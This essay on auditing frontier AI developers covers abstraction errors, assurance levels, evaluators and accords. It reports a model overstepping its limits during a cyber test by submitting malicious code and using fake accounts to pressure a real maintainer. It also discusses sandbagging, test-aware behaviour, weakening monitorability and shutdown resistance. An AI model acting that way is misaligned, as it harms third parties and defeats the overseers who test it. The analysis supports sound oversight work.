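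Vendors also lack the access they would need. They can read an agent's replies and perhaps its logs, but they can't see the models a developer uses only in-house or find out what its staff decided when a test went badly. RiskRubric grades models as well as products, which helps with the first problem but not with the lack of access.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing the wrong conclusion by treating a partial or simplified object as if it were enough to judge the whole. An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. The paper describes four ways this happens:

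- **Portfolio blindness:** The auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.
- **Configuration drift:** The developer changes something around the model after the audit, such as a filter setting, a tool or the rule that decides which model answers which request.
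- **Non-compositional safety and security:** Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm in an agent that chains many tool calls over a long task. The opposite can also happen, when strong controls make a worrying model low-risk.
- **Boundary mismatch in security:** The public service is well defended, but the training systems or stored weights are not. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's filters.

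The first three have counterparts among agents, such as a seller that certifies a harmless agent but sells a different one. The fourth is more specific to frontier developers, because few other software companies own a file that would be so dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the most important level of analysis for auditors is the company as a whole. They want auditors to look at its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They include hardware because a large unannounced training run would show up in chip use.

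Every audit simplifies something, so a critic could accuse any audit of an abstraction error. The concept is most useful when it makes an auditor write down what would have to be true for the finding to apply more widely. Auditing the whole company also creates an error in the other direction. A well-run developer can release one bad product, and a retailer that buys it because of the developer's excellent audit has made the same kind of mistake.

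### Four categories for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover at least four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** people using AI for harmful purposes, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or sexual images made without consent.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** systems acting against the intentions of their developers and users, or with flaws serious enough to make large-scale harm plausible. Permanently deleting critical files is one example.
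- **Information security:** theft of weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of AI systems.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harms that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

These categories form a taxonomy, so it is fair to ask the same things of them as of the vendors' headings.

Brundage and colleagues checked the categories' coverage against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. They report that the categories covered everything except incidents that didn't involve a frontier system, such as those with Waymo's driverless cars, and incidents that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This result gives the categories only limited support, because they are so broad that almost any harm would fit one of them. A taxonomy with the single heading "bad outcomes"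 would have covered all 300 entries. The database also contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

"Unintended system behaviour" covers both incompetence, such as an agent deleting files because it misread an instruction, and the pursuit of something the developer didn't want, such as an agent resisting attempts to shut it down. A careful buyer would want to separate these, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes but could be more dangerous when they resist control. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other taxonomies give loss of control its own category.

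The stolen customer record is as hard to classify here as it was under the vendors' taxonomies. The attacker's planted instruction is misuse, the agent's compliance is unintended behaviour, and the lost record is an information security failure. The choice of category doesn't change a score, because the proposal has no weights and no total. But it could decide which specialist looks at the problem, so Brundage and colleagues make a lead auditor responsible for gaps between subcontractors.

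There is no heading for fairness, labour practices or the environment. The paper is more open than most commercial schemes about what it leaves out. It excludes slow structural effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and explains that these risks are outside its design focus, though it does not oppose auditing them.

The co-authors' commercial interests are also a reason to read the proposal carefully. Two co-authors work for AIUC, one works for UL Solutions, a product testing company, and others work for specialist evaluators that might carry out the audits. The paper recommends that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI, which would create customers for all of these organizations, and it mentions AIUC's proposed underwriting standard as an example of how insurers could reward audits. The paper notes that co-authors need not endorse every claim. The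 proposal isn't simply a sales document, since it also recommends strict boundaries between assurance and consulting. Those would be inconvenient for AIUC, which helps sellers fix their safeguards before it tests them.

### AI Assurance Levels

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

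| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system from outside, plus a limited amount of non-public information | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
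| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

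Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Suppose a developer has a secret model with its safeguards removed. An AAL-1 auditor would probably never learn of it. An AAL-2 auditor might find it if it happened to appear in a sample of computing records. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to account for all major training runs, and an AAL-4 auditor should detect even a relatively small hidden run.

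A high level means that the auditor is confident in the audit's conclusions, not that the company is safe. An auditor could establish with AAL-3 confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. But a press release that mentions only "AAL-2" would invite the same misunderstanding as Microsoft's advertisements for EAL4. To prevent this, the proposal requires each report to state its scope, exclusions and conclusions along with the level.

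The assumptions in the table are mostly about whether the company is honest. A model that behaves differently during testing can mislead an auditor even if everyone at the company tells the truth. Auditors at AAL-2 and above are supposed to look for this, but it is not easy to find.

### What specialist evaluators examine

Government institutes and specialist evaluators such as METR examine areas that have no heading in the commercial schemes. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested leading models for two years: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. RiskRubric's "excessive agency" comes closest to autonomous behaviour, but it concerns whether an agent stays within its limits, whereas AISI also wants to know what a model could do without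 them.

Specialists sometimes test a model with its safeguards switched off, while vendors normally leave them on because customers will use the product that way. Both choices are sensible. Testing with the safeguards on estimates how often the product fails, while testing with them off estimates how bad things could get if someone removed or bypassed them.

A test in July 2026 shows how much a score can miss. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, though nobody was harmed. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model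 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The obvious score for such a test is the share of runs in which the model retrieves the data. Readers would have learned nothing about the maintainer from that score. The important result was how the model behaved, even though the test was supposed to measure what it could do.

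Evaluators also study whether anyone would notice a model misbehaving. Developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. It has also compared ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A sandbagging model could have dangerous abilities and still score low on a test for them, so a low score is less reassuring than it is meant to be.

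Some evaluators review the developer's reasoning as well as its model. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also report that AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. The American government has since expanded this work with agreements, announced in May 2026, to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported.

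The specialists have not solved the problems of commercial testing. Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field as of December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Their assessments usually covered a single point in time, and few looked at a company's governance or safety culture. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluation vendor has many possible customers, but a specialist that offends one of a handful of frontier developers could lose access to a large part of what it studies.

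### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, as people do when an inspector is watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, distinguishes two properties. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that always recognised a test but never changed its behaviour would cause no trouble.

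Evaluation awareness is now very common in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or that it acted differently.

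Anthropic measured something closer to an effect on behaviour by searching the model's internal activity in its own tests for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

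That missing estimate matters a great deal for a score. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its failure rate in those runs, and b its failure rate in the others. The failure rate that the tester observes is

o = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If the model never fails when it suspects a test, then a is zero and b = o / (1 − q). With an observed failure rate of 1%, b is about 1.8% if the model suspects 43% of the tests and 25% if it suspects 96% of them. In the second case, a customer who never makes the model suspicious would face a failure rate 25 times the reported one.

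The same thing happens to a perfect result. As an earlier example showed, 300 clean tests support a claim that an agent fails less than about 1% of the time. If the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only 12 tests remain, and 12 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The tester would need about 7,500 tests to get 300 without that suspicion. Even then, more tests of the same kind may not help much, because the few the model doesn't suspect could be unusual in other ways.

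These worst cases assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 does this. A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed AISI's cyber test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A model like that might behave worse in a test than it would toward people it believed were real.

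A developer would have serious trouble explaining away a bad result by saying the model suspected a simulation. In the original incident, the maintainer was real. The model also frequently attacked in simulations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A good result from a suspicious model deserves less weight than a bad one, since the model may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

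Models' ability to recognize tests also makes progress hard to measure. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Comparing only runs where neither the model's words nor its internal activity showed any suspicion could help show which explanation is right. If attacks had become rarer in those runs too, that would suggest training explains more of the improvement.

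Commercial suites are probably easy to recognise as tests. Some of the probes that Vijil sent to Hans's agent had nothing to do with explaining code changes, and a real user would be unlikely to send them. That doesn't mean the model inside a particular agent will behave differently when tested, and an older or smaller model may not.

Some evidence remains fully valid even if the system recognizes that it is being tested. If the retailer's agent has no permission to email strangers, it can't email them a customer's record, whoever it believes is watching. Checks of permissions, transaction limits and logs are therefore more reliable for this purpose than another thousand test prompts. The retailer can also rely more on the agent's replies to real customers than on its replies to test prompts. Neither kind of evidence helps much in predicting what a frontier model might do with more freedom.

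### Who requires an outside assessment

Rules that require outside assessment can define what the assessor must cover, who may do the work, and what result is good enough. Most of those now in force or on the way leave at least one of these decisions to the developer.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California also requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any.

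Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with their own four categories. The laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but they don't cover emergent social phenomena. State laws built around published frameworks also let developers set much of the standard they must meet, because developers write the frameworks. If an auditor in Illinois checks a company mainly against the company's own framework, the audit will be easier for companies that promised less.

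The proposals for third-party auditors that Whitford reported in August oblige nobody yet, and lawmakers can change the definitions before a vote.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about categories. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its signatories must always assess four risks from their most powerful models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully includes three of their four categories and partly includes the other. The code also calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

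The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the least specific. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
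2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

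Its categories seem to come partly from recent events. Mascellino notes that the words about hacking follow disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached outside their test environments. This is a reasonable way to choose a category, though it favours failures that have already become public.

| Text | Risks to cover | Who may assess | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | A few examples | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, without further definition | Controls operate as the company intended |
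| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company's own criteria |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, which the law defines | Nobody in particular; companies describe their use of third parties | None; companies set thresholds in their frameworks |

Whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" under the accord depends on what the company intended. Suppose one company intends its monitoring to catch half of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and an auditor confirms that it catches half. Another company intends to catch 99% and catches 97%. Only the first company's controls operate as intended, although the second company is far safer. SAS 70 had the same flaw, because each company chose the objectives its auditor checked.

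A sensible report would give both figures, and a board committee that read it could then ask why the first company had aimed so low. But under the accord, the reports go to the committee, not the public, so customers may learn only that an independent assessment took place.

### The criticism from an auditor

In *Schellman CEO*, an essay in Fortune, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), made a similar complaint about the assessor. Desai welcomed the accord but called attention to a "critical gap" in its failure to define who qualifies to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

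She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope, tests those controls and issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She also warns that assessments could become too expensive for small developers.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the essay discloses. Stricter rules about qualifications would benefit a firm that is already qualified and keep out some of its competitors. The essay's argument doesn't depend on this commercial interest, though, and anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions.

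Her example of progress is harder to reconcile with her criticism. She praises the joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for adding technical tests of agents that are repeated every quarter. But AIUC combines advice and testing, which is close to the arrangement she says deserves scrutiny, and Schellman is one of the firms AIUC authorises.

### Whether vague rules lead back to commercial categories

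A company that has promised an independent assessment without specifying what it will cover has good reasons to buy an existing one. Audit firms already have templates and trained staff, the price is known, and a familiar name reassures the board. SOC 2 spread for much the same reasons. If frontier developers do this, they might satisfy a promise about frontier risks with an assessment whose categories were written for customer service agents.

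Desai's essay is some evidence for this, because it is about an accord on frontier models, yet its example of better assurance is a certification for agents that businesses buy. But that is one seller's choice of example, and it doesn't show that any of the six companies plans to use the certification. AIUC's role in the paper by Brundage and colleagues shows that commercial firms want a say in frontier audits, but it isn't evidence that their existing categories will prevail.

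The argument for keeping the law vague is that nobody yet knows the right categories. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and how little agreement there is about the key risks. A law that fixed a list of categories in 2024 might well have left out models' ability to recognise tests. Credit grades stayed in regulators' rules for a long time, which is another reason to hesitate before adding newer ratings.

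Better categories are also appearing. AEF-1 is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, freedom for evaluators to choose their methods, and payment that does not depend on the results. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the same incident on the same day, which let readers see where they disagreed. But AEF-1 and METR's review of Anthropic predate the accord, and AISI is a British public body, so these examples show that better work is possible without showing that vague promises lead to it.

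Lawmakers can set rules for assessors while leaving the list of risks open and regularly revising it. The rules can borrow from accounting, where people have argued about independence for a century. Lawmakers could also require publication of each assessment's scope and exclusions without any agreement about categories.

In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its income. A specialist auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17% of its income from each one, exceeding both limits without doing anything improper. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier audits may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work.

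Large accounting and certification firms would not have this difficulty, because they have thousands of other clients. A strict rule about income could therefore shift frontier audits to the firms most used to SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and push out specialists who know more about the models. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by paying specialists from a common fund, or by making them subcontractors of a larger firm, as Brundage and colleagues propose for other reasons.

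The first assessments under the accord will be better evidence than any of these arguments. The commercial categories will have carried over if the scope sections list data privacy, off-topic outputs and unsafe tool calls, rather than stolen weights, models used only in-house and behaviour when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Outsiders will be able to tell only if the companies publish at least those sections.
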